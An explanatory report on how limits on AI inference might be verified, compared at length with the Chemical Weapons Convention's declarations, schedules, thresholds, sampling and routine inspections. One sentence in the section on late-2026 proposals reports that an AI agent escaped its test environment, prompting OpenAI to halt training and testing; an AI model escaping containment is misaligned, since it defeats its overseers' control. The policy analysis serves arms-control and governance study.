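# Verifying limits on AI inference with the inspection methods of the Chemical Weapons Convention

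## What is a limit on AI inference, and why would anyone need to verify one?

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a question, a piece of software or an image. A limit on inference would be an agreed ceiling on how much of that computing, or which kind, a state or company may do. No such ceiling exists yet, but AI executives and some US lawmakers now talk about slowing the most capable systems. If governments ever agreed on a ceiling, each would want to check that the others were keeping to it. Checking would be difficult because inference takes place in many ordinary commercial buildings, most of them used for things nobody objects to. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) faced a similar problem with commercial chemical plants, which international inspectors have visited since the late 1990s to check what governments report about them.

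### Training, inference and the machines behind both

A language model is a file containing a long list of numbers, called weights, which are set by training. In pretraining, the developer's computers run huge quantities of text through the model and adjust the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually came next. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. After training, the weights stop changing, and inference consists of loading the file and computing with it. Each token (a word or part of one) in an answer requires a new pass through the weights.

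Both jobs run on AI chips, processors that do enormous numbers of simple multiplications in parallel. Thousands of these chips sit together in data centers, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and fast connections. Some chips are much faster than others, so analysts need a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses the H100-equivalent, which compares a chip's on-paper rate of 8-bit operations with that of Nvidia's H100, about 1,979 trillion a second. OpenAI had the use of about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

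Many of these chips can switch between training a model and serving customers within a day. The two activities also overlap, because reinforcement learning requires the model to produce many attempts to be scored, and producing them is inference. A company could therefore report the same hour of computing as either training or inference, which complicates any agreement that limits only one of them.

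Verification means one party to an agreement checking that another is keeping it. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on its own use of AI in research and its allocation of computing. The figures are useful, but an outsider has to take them on trust. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR had deep access to the company, but Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Verification between rival states can only be harder. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, starts from the point that a broad goal has to become a concrete claim that someone can check. For example,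 the goal "keep AI safe" might become the claim "this site ran no more than a set number of chip-hours of inference last year."

### What a cap on training leaves out

Most rules about AI computing have applied to training. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Training is a sensible place to start because the largest training runs are few, expensive and concentrated at a handful of sites. But a limit on training, even if everyone complied with it, would not affect three things.

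The first is copying. A finished model is a file, and whoever holds it can run as many copies as their chips allow. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips, and each running copy occupies eight. As soon as training ends, the same chips can run 12,500 copies, each able to serve many users at once.

The amount of computation used for each answer also matters. Developers can train a model to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers, and such a model tends to do better on hard problems when it takes more steps. Epoch AI describes this as one of the weak points of policies based on training compute, because reasoning training lets models spend longer on a question, so their ability depends partly on what happens after training.

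Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much AI progress could continue under a limit on base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining. The estimate uses a measure called perplexity. If a model gives probabilities p₁ … p_N to the N tokens that actually occur in a test text, its loss is the average of −ln p, and its perplexity is e raised to that loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in five would have a perplexity of 5, and lower is better. Among models with published weights, scores on a broad index of AI ability rose 52 percent as fast at fixed base-model perplexity as they did at the frontier of such models (95 percent interval 35 to 75). If that carried over to the leading companies' private models, a cap on base-model perplexity could at most about halve the speed of progress. Ivanov stresses that this is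 a big assumption. Companies under a cap might also put far more effort into other ways of improving their models, and then the 52 percent figure would be too low.

The last gap, and probably the most serious, is research done by AI. An agent is a model running in a loop, with tools, on a task that may take hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured in the working time of a skilled human, now doubles about every 3.6 months and reaches up to 27 hours for public models. A company with a large fleet of chips can run many agents as researchers, and they may find better ways to train models. Better training methods weaken a training cap because they lower the computing needed for a given level of ability. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic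 Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the computing used to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations in two well-known models, and concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically.

How strongly this supports limiting inference depends on where the danger lies. If it lies in what the most capable model can do, a training cap addresses most of it, since nobody can run a model that hasn't been trained. If it lies in the amount of skilled work that machines can do, in research, hacking or surveillance, a training cap does little once a capable enough model exists. Inference is also how the public benefits from AI, so limiting it would take away some of that benefit immediately, which a cap on future training runs mostly would not.

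### How much of AI computing is inference?

Forecasters disagree about when inference will overtake training, partly because they count different things. Deloitte put inference at about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from half in 2025 and a third in 2023. The research firm Gartner counted only spending on rented cloud infrastructure built for AI. It expected $23.3 billion for inference in 2026 against $19 billion for training, or 55 percent of the total, rising to 59 percent in 2027, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Gartner预估2026年AI推理支出首次超越模型训练* (2026). McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* forecasts that inference will overtake training only by 2030.

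Anthropic, a leading developer, spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to the filing for its stock market listing. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of that went to serving customers. Some of the rest was also inference, because research computing includes the inference used in reinforcement learning and by AI agents. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the company's estimate that AI-driven research took about 12 percent of its research computing during one week in July.

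"Somewhere between under half and two-thirds" is about as much as anyone can responsibly say for 2026. This spread matters for verification because a negotiator might propose freezing inference at its present level, but nobody outside the companies knows what that level is.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. An inference limit that bound only those five would probably not have covered most of the world's AI chips.

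### Three kinds of limit

"Limit inference" could mean at least three different rules, and an inspector would need different evidence for each.

A volume limit caps the total amount of inference. For example, a hypothetical limit might bar any company from using more than five billion H100-equivalent hours for inference in a year. (OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025, running without pause, would supply about 15 billion hours a year for all purposes.) Inspectors would need physical evidence of how many chips there are and how busy they were, and some way of separating inference from training. This is fairly unintrusive, since they wouldn't have to read users' questions. But a volume limit doesn't distinguish between uses of inference. AI-driven research took at most an eighth of Anthropic's computing in that July week, so a company constrained by the limit could protect its research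 agents and turn customers away, which is roughly the opposite of the intention. A limit fixed in H100-equivalents can also loosen over time. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year in which its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times, so the same limit would have allowed nearly 1.8 times as much of this work by the end of that year.

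A model limit restricts which models may run, or where. It could forbid any model above some measured level of ability outside a short list of secured sites. The number of chips hardly matters, since running a forbidden model on a single rack would already be a violation. A foreign inspector would instead need to see which weights the chips have loaded, which is much more sensitive than the number of chips because the weights are the company's most valuable secret. The rule would also need to define when two models count as the same, because a few hours of further training produces a file that differs from the original in nearly every number but behaves almost identically.

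A use limit forbids certain purposes without restricting which models are run or how much. The most careful attempt to draw such a line so far is Westover and Sheffield (2026), *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, who want to restrict the computing that AI companies use to make AI more capable. They want a definition under which cutting the restricted activities would slow progress, companies could not escape by relabeling their work, and reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to classify a case. They note that simply counting everything an AI company does would meet all three criteria, but they prefer a narrower definition that lets companies use computing for safety and keep serving outsiders. They would rather restrict some harmless work than miss harmful work, and they ignore activities that use little computing.

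That last choice is sensible for a law with an auditor inside the company. It is harder to apply under a treaty, because the same model, running on the same chips and writing the same sort of code, may be improving a shopping site or helping to build the next model. An inspector would have to learn what the work was for. Of the three, use limits come closest to what people fear, but they require by far the most intrusive evidence. How much of that evidence inspectors could get from a working data center is a separate technical question.

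### What is on the table in late 2026

US-China diplomacy on AI is limited. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (President Trump's preferred name for AI) and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what either side would have to tell the other. The dialogue's stated purpose is to exchange views. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, ruled out anything more and, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, warned against any drift "toward global governance."

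Trump was blunter, telling reporters on September 26, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). He softened a little in November, saying after he met Xi in Shenzhen that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails," but he gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026).

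In the United States, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on September 29. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, Associated Press, 2026) reports that each company promises internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding." The external audits are a small step toward verification, but they cover a company's own controls rather than any shared limit.

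The companies have gone further on limits than the governments have. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits for the industry, with perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On November 30 the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, built on his proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argue that the limits should be joint because a cautious company otherwise falls behind. When an agent escaped its test environment in September, OpenAI halted both the training and the testing of its strongest models, and it says the halt hurt it against competitors.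 Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the proposal doesn't specify the level of the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen after a breach.

Anthropic replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, with the aim of avoiding AI that improves itself without human oversight. He also listed drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies could also game it, and a cap on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

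Perplexity is also a poor basis for limiting inference because it is a property of the model file, and stays the same whether a company runs the model once or a billion times a day. A perplexity limit could serve as the threshold in a model limit, but it would not restrict how much a company runs the model or what it uses the model for.

As of early December 2026, no government or treaty caps the amount of inference a company or country may run. Some laws forbid particular uses of AI, such as social scoring in the EU, but no government enforces them by counting chips or inspecting another country's data centers.

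### The chemical precedent

The CWC, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, bans chemical weapons. Its drafters could not ban all the chemicals used to make them, because industry needs many of those chemicals. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but is one reaction away from mustard gas. Member states therefore declare the plants that handle listed chemicals or make other organic chemicals above set tonnages, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit some of them. A state that suspects another of cheating can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site, declared or not. There are thousands of declared plants, and most are privately owned. Nearly all do legitimate business, and their owners have trade secrets to protect. Much the same is true of the data centers that run AI models.

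## Which chemicals and factories must be declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention?

The CWC bans any poison that someone intends to use as a weapon, but it requires states to declare only certain chemicals and factories, mostly above set quantities. A state can therefore break the treaty with a chemical that no one had to declare.

### A ban that depends on purpose

Article II of the Convention defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them), "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention." The exception applies only if the types and quantities fit the permitted purpose. Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion. A toxic chemical is one whose chemical action on living things can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals.

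The treaty lists the permitted uses of toxic chemicals, which include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement, and any other use is illegal. According to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a chemical intended for weapons counts as a weapon whether or not it is on any of the Convention's lists of chemicals. The drafters wanted to cover poisons that chemists had yet to develop, according to the arms control website The Trench.

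Chlorine shows why the Convention defines chemical weapons by their intended use and not only by its lists of chemicals. It is on none of the lists, and industry uses it all over the world, yet attackers have recently used it as a weapon, as the OPCW points out in *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*. A cylinder of chlorine at a waterworks is legal, but it becomes a chemical weapon once someone plans to release it over a town.

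Tear gas is a similar case, because police may use it but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. In 2024 Ukraine asked the OPCW for help after an incident on the front line, and OPCW (2025) reports that two laboratories separately found the tear gas CS in a grenade and in soil from a trench. Yet 137 member states declare that they hold riot control agents, which are mainly tear gases.

Quantity is the easiest part of the definition for an inspector to apply. A laboratory that tests antidotes could justify holding a few grams of nerve agent, but not a hundred tonnes. The rest of the definition is hard to verify, because an inspector can identify and weigh a chemical but can't observe what its owner intends. A use limit on AI inference has the same problem. To deal with this, the drafters kept the broad ban and added a narrower system of lists and thresholds, which gives inspectors something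 to measure.

### The three schedules

The lists are called schedules. According to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, they identify chemicals for verification and do not define what a chemical weapon is. The annex also gives the criteria for placing a chemical on a schedule, which weigh its danger against its civilian usefulness.

Schedule 1 covers chemicals that states have made or used as weapons, their close chemical relatives, and ingredients one step away from the finished agent, where these have little or no peaceful use. Sarin and mustard gas are on it, as is saxitoxin, a natural poison that can build up in shellfish. A state must normally give 30 days' notice before sending any Schedule 1 chemical abroad. Laboratories need tiny amounts of saxitoxin for medical and diagnostic work, so the member states later agreed that notice at the time of transfer is enough for up to 5 milligrams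 sent for those purposes.

Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry doesn't make in large commercial quantities. The usual example is thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor also used in ink.

Schedule 3 covers chemicals that could be used as weapons or to make them, but that industry may produce in bulk. Phosgene, for example, was one of the deadliest gases of the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics and pesticides.

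The Convention's controls are tighter the closer a chemical is to being a weapon. A chart in the OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) uses mustard gas to show how the schedules fit together. Mustard gas is in Schedule 1, its ingredient thiodiglycol is in Schedule 2, and thionyl chloride, an ingredient that also has many industrial uses, is in Schedule 3.

Many entries in the schedules cover a whole family of chemicals. An entry may describe a common molecular core and allow any combination of certain side groups, so swapping one side group for another within the allowed range doesn't take a chemical off the schedule. The schedules have only a few dozen entries, but states declared 2,236 scheduled chemicals from 1997 to the end of 2023, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* page of India's National Authority CWC.

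### How much triggers a report

The Verification Annex, the Convention's technical rulebook, gives the quantities. Part VI covers Schedule 1 chemicals and related facilities, Part VII covers Schedule 2, and Part VIII covers Schedule 3. Part IX covers other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), which make organic (carbon-based) chemicals that are on none of the schedules. All four parts are on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

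Most categories have two thresholds. A state must report any site above the declaration threshold, and OPCW inspectors may routinely visit any site above the inspection threshold, which is usually higher.

| Category | What counts | Declare | Open to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, main national facility | Production for permitted purposes | Any amount | Yes |
| Schedule 1, one further site for protective work | Production in a year | Any amount, up to a limit of 10 kg | Yes |
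| Schedule 1, research, medical or pharmaceutical sites | Production in a year | Above 100 g, up to a limit of 10 kg per site | Yes |
| Schedule 2, the incapacitating agent BZ | Production, processing or consumption | Above 1 kg | Above 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals (part A) | Same | Above 100 kg | Above 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors (part B) | Same | Above 1 tonne | Above 10 tonnes |
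| Schedule 3 | Production only | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
| OCPF, unlisted organic chemicals | Production, whole site | Above 200 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
| OCPF, unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Production of one such chemical in one plant | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |

A state may also hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time, acquire no more than one tonne in a year, and use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. Most production must take place at a single small facility in each country, where the annex limits the equipment as well as the output. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and the combined volume of vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres. The vessel limits are useful because an inspector can measure a vessel on any day but must piece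 together annual output from records.

Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes don't have to declare anything to the OPCW. This gap matters because a few milligrams of the nerve agent VX, a Schedule 1 chemical, can kill. National law may partly close it. In Britain, anyone who wants to produce, possess or use these chemicals needs a government licence, with limited exemptions.

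Besides having different tonnage thresholds, Schedules 2 and 3 count different activities. Schedule 2 counts consumption, so a country must declare a factory that buys two tonnes of thiodiglycol and turns it into ink. Schedule 3 counts only production, probably because bulk chemicals have too many users to follow. A factory that buys a thousand tonnes of thionyl chloride and uses all of it need not be declared. The Schedule 2 rules also cover more past years. A site must be declared if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years or expects to in the next one, so a company can't avoid declaration by pausing production for a year. Under both schedules, mixtures with a low concentration of the chemical are generally exempt, unless the chemical is easy enough to recover, and present in a large enough total amount, to pose a risk.

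The inspection thresholds for Schedule 2 chemicals are ten times the declaration thresholds, so many sites that must be declared are exempt from routine inspection. At the end of 2024, only 229 of the 457 declarable Schedule 2 sites were open to routine inspection. The proportion was much higher for Schedule 3, at 374 of 400, because a plant that makes a bulk chemical usually makes a lot of it.

### Factories that make nothing on the lists

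Other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) made up 4,617 of the 5,502 declarable facilities at the end of 2024, or 84 percent. All but 176 of the OCPFs were open to inspection.

Other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) must be declared because a state that wanted chemical weapons could repurpose their equipment instead of building a weapons factory. Many chemical plants, particularly those that make drugs, dyes or pesticides, work in batches. Workers load a reactor, run a reaction, clean the vessel and then make something else, perhaps a dozen products a year. With suitable corrosion-resistant equipment and enough protection for the workers, such a plant could switch to making a weapon or its ingredients. Declarations that covered only listed chemicals would miss the plant until it had already switched. OCPF inspections therefore aim to confirm that the site contains no Schedule 1 chemicals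 and, above all, isn't making any.

The lower threshold for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine follows the same reasoning. Nerve agents such as sarin contain phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulfur. A plant that already handles such chemicals probably has more of the right equipment and skills, so it must be declared at 30 tonnes of a single one. Inspectors can visit a site if one of its plants makes more than 200 tonnes of such a chemical, or if the whole site makes more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals. Sites that make only explosives or only hydrocarbons are exempt, so many oil refineries and petrochemical works do not have to be declared.

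Tonnage is still a crude stand-in for the ability to make weapons. A huge plant that makes one simple solvent in equipment designed for nothing else must be declared, while a small, versatile plant that makes 150 tonnes of specialty chemicals a year may not have to be, although it would be far easier to convert to making weapons. Declarations don't help much in telling such plants apart. An OCPF's declaration gives the owner, the address, the main activities, the approximate number of plants and a broad production range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, but it doesn't have to name any of the chemicals made there. The drafters kept the paperwork light for thousands of mostly harmless factories, so the OPCW knows rather little about each one before an inspector arrives.

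### A year of paperwork for one plant

Every member state has a National Authority, the government office that carries out the Convention at home. Britain's is in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. According to the department's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*, the Authority compiles the country's declarations, looks after visiting OPCW inspectors and licenses work with Schedule 1 chemicals.

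A hypothetical British company that makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, mostly for ink manufacturers, would have to report its production because it exceeds the 1-tonne threshold for Schedule 2 precursors. It could also be inspected because it exceeds the 10-tonne threshold. The company would report to the British government under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, and the government would have to submit the declaration to the OPCW.

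In 2025, the company forecasts how much thiodiglycol it will make in 2026 and in which periods, and enters the figures in the National Authority's online database. The Authority combines them with other companies' figures. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) records that Britain sent its forecast for Schedules 2 and 3 to the OPCW in The Hague on 23 September 2025, ahead of the 1 November deadline. Britain now submits all its declarations through the OPCW's secure online system.

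If the company decides in mid-2026 to take on extra work with a Schedule 2 chemical that wasn't in the forecast, Britain must declare it at least five days before the work begins. In January 2027 the company adds up what it produced in 2026. The National Authority then has until 31 March to send the OPCW the declaration of past activities.

That declaration is far more detailed than an OCPF's. It identifies the building where the plant stands, the plant's production capacity, and whether the plant does only Schedule 2 work or makes other things too. It gives the total amounts of thiodiglycol that the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported. It also lists the purposes, including the types of product made from the thiodiglycol on site, sales to other industries or traders at home, and the countries that received direct exports. If the company stopped all work with thiodiglycol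 at the end of 2026, the site would still have to be declared for the next three years.

Exports allow a check that doesn't depend on one government's honesty. Suppose the company ships eight tonnes to Spain. Britain should report the export and Spain the import, and the OPCW can compare the two. States' declarations for 2023 showed 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the declaration threshold, and the two sides' figures disagreed for 567 of them, or 70 percent. A mismatch can occur without any diversion, for example if a cargo leaves in December and arrives in January, or if a customs office classifies it differently. But if most of the records disagree for ordinary reasons, a real diversion would be difficult to notice among them.

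Countries report Schedule 1 transfers much more consistently. In 2023, both the sending and receiving countries reported 28 of the 29 transfers. These shipments are few, and both governments must notify the OPCW in advance, which gives them a reason to agree on the details.

Britain's National Authority deals with about 350 organisations a year to prepare the country's declarations. In 2025, one organisation filed a declaration of past activities for Schedule 1, nine filed for Schedule 2, none for Schedule 3 and 66 for unlisted organic chemicals. Another 253 filings covered smaller amounts of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, which the Authority collects however small the quantity and adds up into national totals. So most of the organisations it deals with are below the thresholds for declaring a site, but it needs their figures to get the totals right. The number of British organisations declaring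 unlisted organic chemicals peaked at 153 in 1998 and has since fallen by more than half.

### Who files, and when

Declarations of past activities are due 90 days after the year ends, so those for 2025 were due on 31 March 2026. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 66 states with declarable activities that met this deadline, along with 6 that reported having nothing to declare. For 2024, 69 states with declarable activities filed on time and 21 filed late, so 77 percent met the deadline. For 2023, 68 of 88 did, which is also 77 percent (OPCW, 2025).

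Much of the lateness is minor. For 2024, Belgium filed its declaration a day late and Singapore four days late. The countries with the largest chemical industries, including China, the United States, Germany, India and Japan, were on time in both years. A few delays are serious. Kuwait filed its declaration for 2024 on 30 March 2026, almost a year after the deadline.

Missing declarations are a bigger worry than late ones. The OPCW depends on governments to find the factories in their own territory, and it can't select an undeclared site for routine inspection. The declarations that states do make are reasonable but imperfect. In 2024 states updated the entries for 99.5 percent of declarable OCPFs. But after 108 of that year's 200 industrial inspections, inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declarations, and three times a declaration error sent them to an OCPF that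 was not subject to inspection.

### Changing the schedules

The schedules did not change for more than twenty years. In March 2018, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Dawn Sturgess, a British woman, died that summer after contact with the same poison. Novichoks were not on the schedules, so a laboratory could make them without declaring them as Schedule 1 chemicals, although using one to kill was already illegal under the general purpose criterion.

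The Convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes of this kind, which avoids a full treaty amendment. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States made one proposal. Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack and which denied responsibility, made others. The OPCW's Director-General evaluated them in December 2018 and January 2019, and on 27 November 2019 the member states approved changes that added four entries to Schedule 1. The changes took effect for every member on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the Director-General notified the member states.

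The Convention doesn't specify when a state must declare a facility that is already working with a chemical when that chemical is added to the list. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) covers four cases, depending on whether the facility was already declared and whether the work had already started. An undeclared facility that already handled the newly listed chemicals, and planned to continue in 2021, had to be declared by 2 October 2020. The first declarations of past work with these chemicals were due on 31 March 2021, three years after the Salisbury poisoning. An equivalent list for AI models would have to change much faster.

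The longer list was still incomplete. In August 2020, two months after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that was structurally similar to the newly listed Novichoks but was not on the schedules. Poisoning him with it was illegal, but a laboratory that made it would not have had to declare it as a Schedule 1 chemical.

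## What happens in a routine inspection of a chemical plant?

A routine inspection starts with a notice to the government and ends about a month later with a written report. According to guidance for companies from the UK government (2016), the inspectors want to confirm that the site's declaration is accurate and that its activities are consistent with the Convention. Nobody has accused the plant of anything. Among ordinary commercial plants, those that handle Schedule 2 chemicals are inspected most closely, so the example here is the hypothetical British company that makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year.

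### Two days' notice

The OPCW can make up to two routine visits a year to a Schedule 2 site. It decides how often to visit by judging the site's risk, which depends on how toxic the chemicals are, how much of them the site handles and what equipment it has. After the first visit, the government and the OPCW normally sign a facility agreement, which settles details in advance, such as which areas inspectors will see and how they will take samples.

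The OPCW must tell the government at least 48 hours before the team reaches a Schedule 2 plant. The notice is 24 hours for a Schedule 1 facility and 120 hours for a Schedule 3 site or an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF), according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention (2024). The British government would acknowledge the notice, telephone the company and send escorts to meet the team at the airport.

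Under Part II of the Verification Annex, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the OPCW sends every government the names, nationalities and ranks of its proposed inspectors, and each government has 30 days to accept or reject them. A government may also reject an inspector later, but not after it has received notice of a visit by that inspector.

At the plant, managers brief the inspectors for up to three hours on the layout, the work and the safety rules. The inspectors then have up to 96 hours on site, not counting briefings, unless both sides agree to more.

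### Comparing the plant with its paperwork

The inspectors must verify that the site isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals, that it handled the amounts of Schedule 2 chemicals it declared, and that none of those chemicals was used for a forbidden purpose.

The inspectors can check the amounts with a material balance. Suppose the company declared 40 tonnes of production for 2026 and had 3 tonnes in its tanks at the start of the year and 5 at the end. Then 38 tonnes must have left the tanks. If the invoices show 30 tonnes sold to British ink makers and 8 shipped to Spain, the records agree. If they show only 35 tonnes, the company has to explain the other three, which might have gone into a spoiled batch or might never have existed because a gauge was badly calibrated. The method therefore can't rule out small diversions. But the production figure should also fit the raw materials bought, the batch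 logs and the waste sent away, and a company that wanted to hide a large diversion would have to falsify all of these records consistently.

Inspectors also compare the records with the equipment. They follow the production line from the raw material tanks through the pipes and reactors to the drums of finished product. If the reactor makes one tonne per batch and each batch takes two days, 40 tonnes would occupy it for 80 days, and the inspectors would ask what it was used for during the rest of the year. They look at stores, control rooms and waste treatment, and watch for equipment or protective gear that the declared work doesn't need. They may interview staff with a government representative present. If they want a photograph, the plant's side takes it. The company can negotiate over what the team sees, under rules called managed access.

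### Testing a sample without reading the recipe

A plant's records and equipment can look right even if it makes something else between visits. Chemical traces are harder to hide, so inspectors may ask for a sample, such as liquid from a waste line or a wipe from equipment. Plant staff normally take the sample while the inspectors watch. The inspectors then analyze it on site with their own instruments.

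The usual method combines gas chromatography with mass spectrometry. The instrument heats a little of the prepared sample into a vapor, and a stream of gas carries the vapor through a long, very thin coated tube. Some chemicals cling to the coating more than others, so they come out at different times. As each chemical emerges, a mass spectrometer hits it with electrons, which break its molecules into charged fragments, and records the masses of the fragments. To identify the chemical, software compares the pattern of masses, and the time at which the chemical emerged, with a library of known chemicals. Some chemicals don't vaporize well, so the analyst first reacts them with a reagent that makes them more volatile, and the library has separate entries for the products.

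A full analysis would list nearly everything in the sample, including the company's secret ingredients. The OPCW therefore normally runs the software in a "blinded" mode, which shows the inspector only the matches with the library of relevant chemicals. If a result is ambiguous, the inspector can ask the government for permission to see the full data. A similar arrangement would be valuable in a data center, where an inspector needs to know whether a forbidden model is running but shouldn't read users' questions.

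The library determines which chemicals the test can find. The on-site version contains scheduled chemicals and some harmless ones, which were added to prevent false alarms in inspections concerning item 11 in part B of Schedule 2, a family of amino alcohols (OPCW, 2026). Without a harmless compound to match against, the software might report a scheduled chemical that resembles it. The on-site library omits chemicals associated with old chemical weapons because they are irrelevant to a working factory. A more serious weakness of blinded mode is that it would probably not report a new nerve agent absent from the library. Inspectors would then have to notice something odd about the plant itself.

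Most routine inspections involve no sampling. Those that do establish procedures that the OPCW can use in rarer, non-routine sampling missions, as *The verification regimes implementation* (2024) points out.

### The report

Within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, the team meets the government's representatives and the plant's managers to clarify any ambiguities and hand over its preliminary findings in writing. The team leader signs the document, and a government representative countersigns it to acknowledge the contents without necessarily agreeing with them.

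The inspectors have ten days to write a final report, which may contain only facts relevant to compliance. An inspector who disagrees with colleagues may attach a separate observation. The government can add comments, and the report and comments must reach the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection. If uncertainties remain, the Director-General asks the government to clear them up. If the government can't, or if the facts suggest a violation, the Director-General informs the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing committee of 41 member states.

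### A shorter look at everyone else

Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs get more warning and much less scrutiny. Inspectors must leave after 24 hours unless the government agrees to an extension, and they can see records only if they and the government agree that it would help. Neither type of site needs a facility agreement. At an OCPF, the inspectors don't try to account for every tonne.

The table combines these rules with the number of inspections in 2025 and the number of sites open to inspection at the end of 2024. The last column divides sites by inspections, as if the OPCW visited every site once before returning to any.

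| Type of site | Notice | Time on site | Inspections in 2025 | Sites open to inspection | Years for a full round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours | No fixed limit | 11 | 28 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | 96 hours | 49 | 229 | 4.7 |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | 24 hours | 10 | 374 | 37 |
| OCPF | 120 hours | 24 hours | 130 | 4,441 | 34 |

So a company that makes only unlisted chemicals could expect a one-day visit about once in a generation.

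### How the OPCW chooses among thousands of factories

A computer selects OCPFs for inspection by weighted lottery. The Verification Annex gives three factors for the weights: a fair geographical spread, what the OPCW knows about each site's characteristics and activities, and proposals by member states.

Weights make some plants more likely to be inspected, but any plant can still be chosen. Suppose a country has 1,000 simple plants with a weight of 1 and 100 versatile ones with a weight of 5. The versatile plants have 500 of the total weight of 1,500, so they would get a third of the visits despite being an eleventh of the sites. It is hard to tell which plants are versatile because OCPF declarations contain so little detail. The OPCW has to infer a plant's relevance from information such as the site's main activities, its production range and whether it makes chemicals containing phosphorus,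 sulfur or fluorine. In 2008, it changed its method to direct more visits to the plants that seemed most relevant.

State proposals could have added outside knowledge, since one government may have reason to wonder about a plant in another country. But the Convention left members to agree on how the proposals would work, and they argued for years without settling it. The method in use has relied on the other two factors. Part of the difficulty is that a proposal to visit a particular plant looks rather like an accusation, and the Convention already has a procedure for accusations.

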